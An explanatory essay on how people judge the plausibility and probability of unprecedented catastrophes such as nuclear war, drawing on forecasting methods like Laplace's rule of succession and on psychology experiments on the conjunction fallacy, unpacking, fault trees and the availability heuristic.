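# How people judge the plausibility of unprecedented catastrophes

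## Possible, plausible and probable: the terms, and how a judgment can be checked

Insurers know roughly how many houses burn in a year because house fires happen often enough to count. An unprecedented scenario is a possible event of a kind that has never happened, so there is no past frequency to consult. Examples include a war in which nuclear weapons kill tens of millions of people and the loss of human control over advanced AI. People still form opinions about such scenarios, often when they first hear of them, and those opinions affect what governments prepare for. Psychologists, forecasters and risk analysts have studied how people form these opinions and how far the opinions can be trusted.

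### Three judgments about one scenario

Suppose someone says that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045. A listener can ask whether this could happen at all, whether it seems realistic, and how likely it is.

A possibility judgment is a yes-or-no answer to whether something could happen. Nearly everyone would say that a nuclear catastrophe could, since the weapons exist. Plausibility is how well a scenario fits what a person already knows, and people experience it as the feeling that "this could really happen". Probability is how likely the scenario is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and a sample of the US public to estimate the probability of a nuclear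 catastrophe. The median estimates were 5% for the experts, 1% for the superforecasters and 10% for the public, all of which are consistent with judging the catastrophe possible.

Vague words blur the difference. In polls that Williams and colleagues cite, the share of US adults who called a nuclear war within ten years "very likely" or "fairly likely" rose from 34% in February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, to 67% two years later. That is hard to reconcile with a public median of 10%. The questions differ, because a nuclear war could kill far fewer than 10 million people, but "fairly likely" can also cover a wide range of probabilities. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the odds of success at 30% and reported this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance",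 which he reportedly understood as favorable.

The three judgments can also differ when people use the words carefully. A fire in one's own kitchen tonight is plausible because every step of it is familiar, yet the odds against it are many thousands to one. A shared birthday in a group of 23 people feels like a coincidence, but it is slightly more likely than not. *A Model of Plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) uses the example of a balloon that lands on a pin. It is plausible that the balloon bursts. It could also melt if the pin were extremely hot, but that is less plausible because the listener has to invent a detail the story doesn't mention.

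In Connell and Keane's account, a person first builds a mental picture of the scenario, filling the gaps with inferences, and then checks how well the picture fits prior knowledge. The scenario seems more plausible when more separate pieces of knowledge support those inferences, and less plausible when the explanation is more convoluted or needs more hypothetical elements. Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, reached a related view from 23 real cases in which people tried to make sense of complex situations: people string events into a story and ask, at each transition, whether one state could lead to the next. On either account, an unprecedented scenario starts at a disadvantage because the listener has fewer memories to support it and must conjecture more. Both reasons concern what the listener knows, and may have little to do with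 the hazard.

Whether people keep plausibility and probability apart in practice is less clear. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, observed that even people who work in futures studies often use the three words interchangeably. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this in an experiment with 264 graduates. Each participant saw diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths in England and of UK house prices, then gave a high and a low future value for each. The researchers asked some participants for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. For house prices, which had the simpler diagram, the gap between high and low averaged about £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". For COVID-19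 deaths, they found no reliable difference between "plausible" and "probable".

Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat the two words as near-synonyms. That seems a little strong, since the house-price answers differed somewhat and the COVID-19 answers varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It is safer to conclude that people's answers stay close to what they have already seen, whichever word is used.

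### What a clean record shows

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often events of a given class happen. For an unprecedented scenario, the count of past events is zero or depends on which class the forecaster picks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes this problem in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Participants most often used a base rate of zero for nuclear catastrophe, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer people than the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity. Some participants counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Others excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which brought the count back to zero. One team noted that such choices changed the resulting probability by a factor of ten or more.

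A few people conclude that without data the odds must be 50/50. Rob Wiblin, of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests asking them several such questions at once, which works because their answers will contradict each other. Someone who gives a 50% chance of nuclear war next year for lack of data would have to give the same chance for each year after. Over ten years, that implies a 99.9% chance of war, but the same person would also have given a 50% chance for the decade as a whole.

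The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), had a better method. Before looking at the record, he treated the unknown chance of an event as equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The record then shifts the weights towards the values that fit it. If the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens on the next trial is

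(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is the rule of succession. Laplace applied it to the sunrise. The sun had risen on each of the 1,826,213 days of recorded history, so he put the odds that it would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. For an event that has never happened, *s* is 0 and the formula becomes 1/(*n* + 2). Eighty years without a nuclear catastrophe give a probability of 1/82, or about 1.2% a year.

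Doctors use a different calculation, the "rule of three", for a complication that nobody has seen yet. If the yearly chance of an event is *p*, the chance of *n* years in a row without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n*. If the yearly chance were any higher, *n* years without the event would occur less than 5% of the time. After 80 years without the event, its chance is at most about 3/80, or 3.75%, a year, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever the literature reports a complication rate of zero.

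The 1.2% figure is an estimate and 3.75% is a ceiling, and both leave a wide range of yearly chances open. If the yearly chance were 10%, 80 years would pass without the event only about once in 4,600 tries, so the record nearly rules that out. But 80 years would pass without it 45% of the time if the yearly chance were 1%, 92% of the time if it were 0.1%, and more than 99% of the time if it were 0.01%. The record therefore does little to distinguish among the last three, although the highest is 100 times the lowest.

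The forecaster's prior beliefs have to fill that gap. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example. An old contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. None of the 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The rule of three puts the ceiling for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. An analyst who starts by expecting the new agent to resemble the old one gets a ceiling of 0.11% and a best estimate of 0.022%. Even supposedly neutral starting points give different results. Replacing Laplace's prior with the Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also commonly use, cuts the nuclear estimate from 1.2% a year to 0.6%.

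Laplace's rule implies a chance of about 20% that the clean record ends within the next 20 years. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave lower estimates in their forecasts for 2045. Presumably they considered more than the count alone, and the less worried participants in the survey cited the long success of deterrence.

### When the conditions change

Both rules treat each year as another trial of the same kind. Laplace recognized that this assumption can fail. If someone changes the coin at every throw, he wrote, "the past can shed no light upon the future". He also calculated the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, a figure people have often mocked, as the blog post *The sun always rises?* (2009) recalls. He immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands why the sun rises.

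The years before a technology existed are no evidence about its risks. The centuries before 1945 contain no nuclear wars because there were no nuclear weapons. For a two-year-old technology that has not yet caused a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of one per year. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 150%, which is impossible for a probability (Eypasch and colleagues restrict the rule to *n* above 30). A longer record helps only if the technology stays much the same. If each year's version is much more powerful than the last, a clean record comes mostly from versions that are no longer in use.

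The same problem affects nuclear weapons to a lesser degree. In *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), Rethink Priorities derives an annual probability of about 1.4% from one wartime use in 74 years, but advises against putting much weight on that figure. In 1945 the United States was the only nuclear power and had no retaliation to fear.

One alternative is to break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of the steps that have happened before, as engineers do for reactors and spacecraft. Martin Hellman applies a simple version of this to nuclear deterrence and gets a failure rate on the order of 1% a year. A study of near misses that Rethink Priorities cites put the probability of accidental war between the US and Russia at 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The interval is so wide because none of the many false alarms has led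 to a launch, so the analyst still has to put a number on a step with no precedent.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters who make many predictions build a record that others can score. Calibration is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them happen. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

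These checks do not work well on a single rare event. In 2005 US Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack. The median answer was 10% within five years and 20% within ten, and as Rethink Priorities notes, both periods passed without one. The ten-year forecast therefore scores 0.04, while a forecaster who had answered 1% would score 0.0001. Despite the gap in scores, the outcome is only weak evidence for the lower forecast, because both forecasters thought a decade without an attack was more likely. They gave it probabilities of 80% and 99%, so it favors the lower forecast by a ratio of only about 1.24 to 1.

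By 2045 we will have learned even less about whether the superforecasters' 1% or the experts' 5% was the better estimate. If no catastrophe has happened, the evidence will favor the superforecasters by 99 to 95. If one has, it will favor the experts by five to one, but from only a single case. Telling two such forecasters apart with any confidence would take about a hundred independent hazards, of which one forecaster would expect one to strike and the other would expect five.

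Scoring can also reward forecasters for always saying no, which is useless for anticipating rare disasters. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2022), imagines a futurist who answers every prediction of upheaval with a flat no and gets the best Brier score of anyone. If the true chance of an event is 0.1%, a forecaster who always answers 0% scores, on average, only one millionth of a point worse than one who answers 0.1%.

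### Checking the cue

It is hard to score anyone's judgment from one outcome, so it makes more sense to check the cues that people rely on. A cue is a feature of a scenario or its source that people use to judge plausibility, such as detail, familiarity or resemblance to a film. Cue validity is how well a cue separates real dangers from false ones. People rely on the cue "sounds absurd" when they reject a claim because it is very unlike anything familiar (the absurdity heuristic). In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 alarming scenarios are real dangers. Half of those 10 sound absurd, as do 95% of the other 990.

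| Invented figures, rounded | Sounds absurd | Does not sound absurd | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| False alarm | 940 | 50 | 990 |
| Total | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |
| Share that is real | 0.5% | 9% | 1% |

A person who dismisses every scenario that sounds absurd is right 940 times out of 945, but dismissing scenarios at random would also be right 99% of the time. Sounding absurd lowers a scenario's chance of being real from 1% to about 0.5%, and dismissing every scenario that sounds absurd discards half of the real dangers. Not sounding absurd is much more informative, because it raises the chance from 1% to 9%. With these figures, it is reasonable to use absurdity to choose what to examine first, but it gives little reason to leave the rest unexamined.

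Ten in eleven of the 55 scenarios that pass are still false, because the base rate is low. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) shows how strong this effect can be. After about 13,000 negative results in a screening program, Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a disorder that affects one child in 250,000. If the test never gives false positives, she certainly has the disorder. If it gives one in 13,000, her chance of having it is 4.9%. About 13,000 negative results are too few to tell these two cases apart with any confidence. Winkler and colleagues point out that using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate is not a cautious choice here, since it lowers her chance to 1.8% and so makes her look safer.

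Alexander's essay describes a security guard who learns to assume that every noise is the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time but would miss every robber. The problem gets worse when experts privately rely on the same cue as everyone else. A listener who already thinks there is a 99.9% chance that nothing will happen hears several experts agree, takes their agreement as fresh evidence and raises the estimate to 99.999%, even though nobody has looked at anything new.

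People who rely on a cue may not notice that it has no validity. Suppose that 1% of scenarios are real dangers, and that "sounds absurd" flags 95% of the real dangers and 95% of the rest. A flagged scenario would then be as likely to be real as any other, but a person who dismissed it would still be right 99 times in 100.

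## Forecasting a Soviet invasion of Poland: how added detail changes judged probability

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment on 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting, held in Istanbul in July 1982, seven months after Poland's communist government imposed martial law. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work.

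One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations, both in 1983. Each forecaster saw only one version and picked one of nine answers, from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (Both figures are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

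These averages contradict each other, because every future that contains both an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension. If A is the invasion and B the suspension, then

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A) ≥ P(A and B)

since a probability cannot be negative. It makes no difference whether A causes B. People who judge two events together as more probable than one of them alone commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman keep that term for people who see both statements and still rank them the wrong way round. No single forecaster in Istanbul did that, and the contradiction appears only when one compares the groups.

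The second average is 3.4 times the first. That difference is smaller than the step between the two lowest answers above "less than .01%" on the answer sheet, which were 0.1% and 0.5%. The added detail raised the average only modestly, but consistent beliefs would not allow any increase.

### Details that explain each other

Tversky and Kahneman had already tried the same design on 245 students at the University of British Columbia. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and gave an average of 2.2%. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that year causing a flood of that size. They gave an average of 3.1%, even though the first question also covered floods with other causes, such as a hurricane or a burst dam elsewhere on the continent.

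In a third pair of questions, the forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in US oil consumption and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller here because anyone who imagines such a fall thinks of high prices anyway. Their experiments on crime are consistent with this explanation. Students ranked the statement that a suspect had killed an employee as more likely when it included the motive of stopping the employee from talking to the police. In several problems of this type, adding a motive raised the judged probability when the motive was reasonable but did not come to mind unprompted.

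The link between the details seems to matter more than their number. In one problem about a man picked at random for a health survey, 58% of students thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the share of errors fell to 29%. An age and a heart attack make a story only when they belong to the same person. This fits the view of Klein and colleagues that people test a story by asking whether each state could lead to the next. It is also close to the simulation heuristic, in which people judge an event's probability by how easily they can imagine a story that leads to it.

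Judging each step of a story separately hides how quickly the chance of failure grows. Suppose a story of catastrophe has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. A listener who checks the steps one at a time finds each one likely, but the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each step would need a probability of about 87% for the story to have even odds.

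A catastrophe is more likely when it has several separate possible causes. If there are five independent routes to it, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. People tend to underestimate such probabilities. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, gives an example with seven independent events. People overestimate the chance that all seven will happen when each has a 90% probability (the correct figure is 48%), and underestimate the chance that at least one will happen when each has a 10% probability (52%).

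Some people even judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found this mistake to be very common, and the answers looked as if people were averaging the two likelihoods. Averaging would also explain why adding a likely detail can make an unlikely event seem more likely. But it can't explain the answers to one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems about a runner. In that problem, 48% of students ranked the combination of a fast second half and a mile under four minutes as more likely than either one alone, and an average can't be higher than both of its parts.

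### Causes that nobody lists

The set of all routes is especially easy to underestimate when nobody has written them down. Engineers who assess a new technology often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches back into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a study they published in 1978 on whether people notice missing branches. The full diagram for a car that would not start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

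Other participants saw a diagram with three of the six named branches removed. Leaving out a branch such as ignition failure does not make that problem less common, so the removed branches' share should have moved to "all other problems", but most of it did not.

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "All other problems", full diagram | "All other problems", shortened diagram | Share needed for consistency |
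|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same diagram moved about 16%. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors and still did not adjust fully.

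The benchmark in the last column comes from other people's answers to the full diagram, not from garage records, so the study shows that the answers were inconsistent but not which group knew more about cars. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. This result is more worrying for unprecedented scenarios, because people who can name few causes of a catastrophe may conclude that it is improbable.

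*Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons for this: availability, ambiguity and credibility. The omitted causes may not come to mind. People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so assign some of the missing failures to the branches they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important, which is a reasonable assumption about most diagrams.

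Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of such results. On their view people attach probabilities to descriptions, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different ones. Each description has some support, *s*, which is roughly how much evidence for it a person brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

The central assumption is that a category has less support under its general name than when its parts are listed. Tversky and Koehler call listing the parts "unpacking". Suppose four outcomes are equally likely and each has a support of 1. A person judging one of them weighs it against "anything else", which should have a support of 3. If the person gives that vague label a support of only 2, they will answer 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, instead of 25%. If four people each judge a different outcome this way, their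 answers will add up to 133%.

Doctors make a similar error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to judge the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years, which add up to 164%. When 149 medical students judged the same man's chances of leaving hospital alive or dying there, the averages were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99%. So the physicians were not simply exaggerating the probability of any outcome they were given. With only two outcomes, the alternative is as specific as the outcome being judged, so people overlook little of its probability.

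That last result does not always hold. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100% for pairs of complementary events, which the original theory does not allow. The evidence for unpacking itself is stronger. In another of the medical experiments, 59 hospital doctors considered a young woman with abdominal pain. Some saw a list of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. The others saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was given 31% by the first group and 16% by the second.

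Unpacking also affects what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues found that 32% of medical students ordered a brain scan for a patient with fever and headache when the description listed five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis. Both groups read that many diagnoses were possible. Yudkowsky's chapter cites a 1993 study by Johnson and colleagues in which business students about to travel to Bangkok offered more for terrorism insurance that covered less. On average, they offered $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip.

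### Whether the errors are real

Much of the dispute has been about another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, which describes a woman named Linda. She is 31, single and outspoken, and as a student she studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

Critics reply that the students were following the rules of conversation. Next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", the plain "bank teller" can sound like "bank teller who is not a feminist", and the majority made no mistake if they read it that way. Tversky and Kahneman changed the plain statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked students which statement they would bet on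 for $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. The original wording probably accounts for a good part of the 85%, but far from all of it.

A similar reply is that people hear "probable" as "plausible" or "believable". Derbyshire and colleagues found that people do mix up these words, but Tversky and Kahneman got the same error in a dice game that didn't use the word "probable". The die had four green faces and two red ones, and players won $25 if the sequence they had chosen turned up in 20 rolls. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without its first green. The longer sequence looks more like the die because it has more green, but it cannot turn up unless the shorter one does too.

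Neither objection weakens the Istanbul result much. Each forecaster saw only one statement, so a second statement couldn't have changed how they read it, and they answered in percentages. They may well have based those percentages on how plausible the statement felt, which would explain the error but wouldn't make their answers correct.

The forecasters probably did not judge how likely a suspension would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded, though that misreading could explain the error, since the probability of B given A can easily be higher than the probability of B. Anyone who took an invasion for granted would surely have put the chance of a diplomatic break far above 0.47%, so the forecasters must have allowed for an invasion being improbable. Tversky and Kahneman checked for the same misreading in the health survey. Students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of the men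 were over 55 and had had a heart attack, while other students, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, gave an average of 59%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people anchor on the higher figure and do not adjust down far enough.

Gigerenzer (1991), the best-known critic of this research, argued that the laws of probability do not settle questions about single events such as Linda's job, and that many supposed errors disappear when people think in counts. The health survey gives him considerable support. In it, 65% of students made the error when asked for percentages, compared with 25% when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they also estimated the number of men over 55 first. Yudkowsky passed over this effect of changing the question when he wrote in 2006 that the fallacy had survived every test meant to disprove it.

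Still, the percentage of men in a survey is a frequency, and most students got it wrong. Counting also does not help much when nobody compares the two quantities. One group of students estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "-ing". A different group estimated about five seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every word of the first kind is also one of the second. People who hear about a future catastrophe are usually in the same position, since they get one description and have no reason to think of the other. An unprecedented scenario also has no cases to count. The nearest substitute is to imagine 1,000 versions of the coming year, ask in how many the superpowers break off relations, and then ask how many of those include an invasion of Poland.

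Training in statistics helps in the same limited way. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the Linda problem when they saw both statements together. When different people judged each statement, trained and untrained groups gave similar answers.

Nick Tarleton offered a different defence in the comments on an essay about the Istanbul experiment, published on the online forum LessWrong. He pointed out that the longer question may have contained information the forecasters lacked. If an invasion of Poland was the one realistic route to a diplomatic break, and nobody would have thought of it unprompted, then the people who read about it were right to give a higher probability. Another commenter, Hastings, gave a purer example using a very long number. It is hard to tell whether such a number has a factor that begins with 2, but if someone names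 the factor, a computer can check the claim in seconds.

Tarleton's explanation fits the smaller effect for oil prices, where people would have thought of the added detail themselves. It would also make the Istanbul result an example of the fault-tree effect, with the group asked the plain question failing to think of causes. It does not explain the Linda or dice results, where everyone could see both options and the longer one told them nothing new. Both kinds of error probably occur. The Istanbul figures show that 0.14% was too low, 0.47% was too high, or both, but not how much each error contributed. Each group had thought it more than 99% likely that the event it was asked about would not happen in 1983, and neither event did.

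### "Something like this"

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) recommends treating every detail in a forecast as a burden. He imagines someone describing a nanotechnology war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement. A listener should ask how the speaker knows that it will be China. Evidence for one part of such a story does not support the other parts, even though the speaker presents them together.

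Yudkowsky also writes that the Istanbul forecasters should have been wary of the word "and" and should have thought about all the reasons the superpowers might break off relations. Being wary of "and" would have lowered their estimate for the invasion and the suspension together, while considering more reasons would have raised their estimate for the suspension alone. People who remember only the first piece of advice become less swayed by any particular story, but they may still underestimate the probability of the catastrophe it illustrates.

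A commenter, Richard, objected that people who tell detailed stories about the future usually mean that something similar will happen, not that every detail will come true. *Frankenstein* has practically no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments to readers who would get little from a general warning. Richard conceded that some readers will mistake the invented details for the claim.

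This seems to describe correctly what such stories are for. But it leaves open how much "something like this" covers, and a speaker who never specifies can abandon any detail that is challenged. A listener can test whether a detail matters by changing it and seeing if the argument still works. If any of a dozen countries could take China's place, then China was only an illustration, and the relevant probability is the larger one that any of them would fill the role. If the argument needs China in particular, China's involvement is one more thing that has to be true.

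Refuting one story about a catastrophe may barely change the probability that the catastrophe happens. Suppose it could come about by ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance, for a total of about 9.6%. A critic who proves that one route is impossible refutes the story about that route, but lowers the total only to 8.6%. Yudkowsky makes this point about human extinction in his 2006 chapter, since extinction could result from any of several known risks or from something nobody has thought of. He adds that a list of alternatives makes an awkward prophecy. A speaker who wants to hold an audience will prefer a single story.

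Listing every route can also make the total too high. The physicians' four average estimates added up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. Someone who estimates ten routes to disaster separately and adds up the answers could easily overshoot in the same way. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, and not to weigh one specific diagnosis against an unnamed remainder. For catastrophes, this would mean spelling out the ways things could go well as carefully as the ways they could go badly.

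Detail is often a sign of truth in daily life, so it is tempting to treat it as one in a forecast. Another commenter on the essay, FiftyTwo, suggested that people's sense of what is likely developed to catch liars. A witness can give the time and place of an event, while someone making it up may struggle to. A forecaster hasn't witnessed the event, so the detail in a forecast mostly reflects how much work its author put in.

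Detail makes reassuring stories more convincing in the same way. Yudkowsky describes an expert who says that some technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, where the failure of any one of them could be fatal. If each has an 80% chance of holding, all five hold only about a third of the time. If instead each safeguard is enough on its own, disaster requires all five to fail, which has only a 0.03% chance if they fail independently. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, as Slovic and colleagues recount, the control cables of the safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

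## Imagining an invented disease: how ease of imagination changes judged probability

The Istanbul forecasters read a story someone else had written. Psychologists have also studied what happens when people imagine an event themselves, and one well-known experiment used an invented disease.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an illness supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused low energy, aching muscles and severe headaches, which nearly everyone has had. Others read that it caused an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. Within each group, some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the disease. All the students then rated how likely they were to catch it.

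Students who imagined the familiar symptoms gave a higher rating than students who had only read about them, while those who tried to imagine the unfamiliar symptoms gave a lower one.

Among students who read the same description, those who imagined the disease gave different ratings from those who did not, even though they had no extra information about it. The direction of the difference depended on how easy the symptoms were to imagine. Comparing students who read different descriptions is less informative, because a disease that causes headaches may well be more common than one that attacks the liver, so it could be reasonable to rate the two differently.

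Earlier experiments had found only that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Sherman and colleagues cite a 1982 study in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine a victory for either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did, although the exercise had given them no information about the voters.

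Carroll's second experiment gave less clear results. He asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better record, perhaps because a record is harder to picture than a bowl game.

### From a picture to a probability

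Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a method called the availability heuristic. For example, someone who immediately recalls several burglaries in her town concludes that burglary is common there. The method often works, because people usually have more memories of common events. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people heard a list of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and said afterwards that it had contained more men.

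Nobody has memories of an unprecedented scenario, so people can instead use the simulation heuristic, which Kahneman and Tversky described later. To do this, people start from the world as it is, change something, and imagine what would follow. The outcome seems likely if they can reach it without large or strange changes, and unlikely if they can't think of a way it could happen.

Together, the two heuristics could explain the results for the invented disease. A student asked to imagine headaches and aching muscles can draw on memories of flu. When then asked how probable the disease is, the student recalls the image at once and takes this as a sign that the disease is likely. A student who tries to imagine an inflamed liver doesn't know what one feels like, and takes the failure as a sign that the disease won't happen.

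Other researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because an explanation supplies causes. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and they answered no differently from students who only imagined it. This supports availability, although a modest difference could easily have gone undetected in samples of fewer than 100.

Derek Koehler reviewed these experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and offered another explanation. To imagine or explain an outcome, a person has to treat it as true for a while. Koehler argued that this alone raises confidence, because it changes how the person reads the evidence and what further evidence they look for. His account fits Carroll's results well, since imagining and explaining both require the same assumption. It fits the invented disease results less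 well. Students who couldn't picture the liver disease may never have treated it as true, which would explain why their ratings did not rise, but not why they fell.

### The feeling of ease and the content that comes to mind

"Easy to bring to mind" can refer to how easy the process feels or to how much material a person finds, and the early experiments could not separate the two. *availability heuristic considered ambiguous*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of words containing the letter *k*. English has about twice as many words with *k* in third place as in first, but people tend to think the opposite. They may be judging by how quickly words like "kitchen" come to mind, or by how many such words they think of. The psychologist Shelley Taylor had pointed out that the second explanation would make the heuristic rather trivial, since people always judge from what comes to mind.

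Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested whether people judge themselves by the content of what they recall or by how easily they recall it. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. Six occasions are easy to recall and twelve are hard, but twelve provide more evidence, so women who judged by content should have felt more assertive after listing twelve assertive acts. Instead, those who listed twelve rated their assertiveness at 5.2 out of 10, and those who listed six rated it at 6.3. Unassertive acts had the reverse effect, with ratings of 6.2 after twelve and 5.2 after six. In a second experiment, independent judges checked whether people asked for twelve examples had padded their lists with weak ones, and found no sign of it.

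In a third experiment, 78 students had a reason to disregard how easy or hard recall felt. They listened to meditation music while recalling their examples. The researchers told some of them that the music made assertive memories easier to recall, and told others that it did this for unassertive memories. Students who easily found six assertive acts could attribute the ease to music said to help with assertive memories, while those who struggled to find twelve could attribute the difficulty to music said to help with unassertive ones.

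| Examples recalled | Self-rating (1 to 9) when the music did not explain the feeling | Self-rating when it did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 assertive | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 12 assertive | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 6 unassertive | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 12 unassertive | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The earlier pattern returned among students who could not attribute the feeling to the music. Among those who could, more examples led to stronger self-ratings, as one would expect if they were judging by the content of the examples rather than the feeling. The design is elegant, but each of these averages comes from only nine or ten people.

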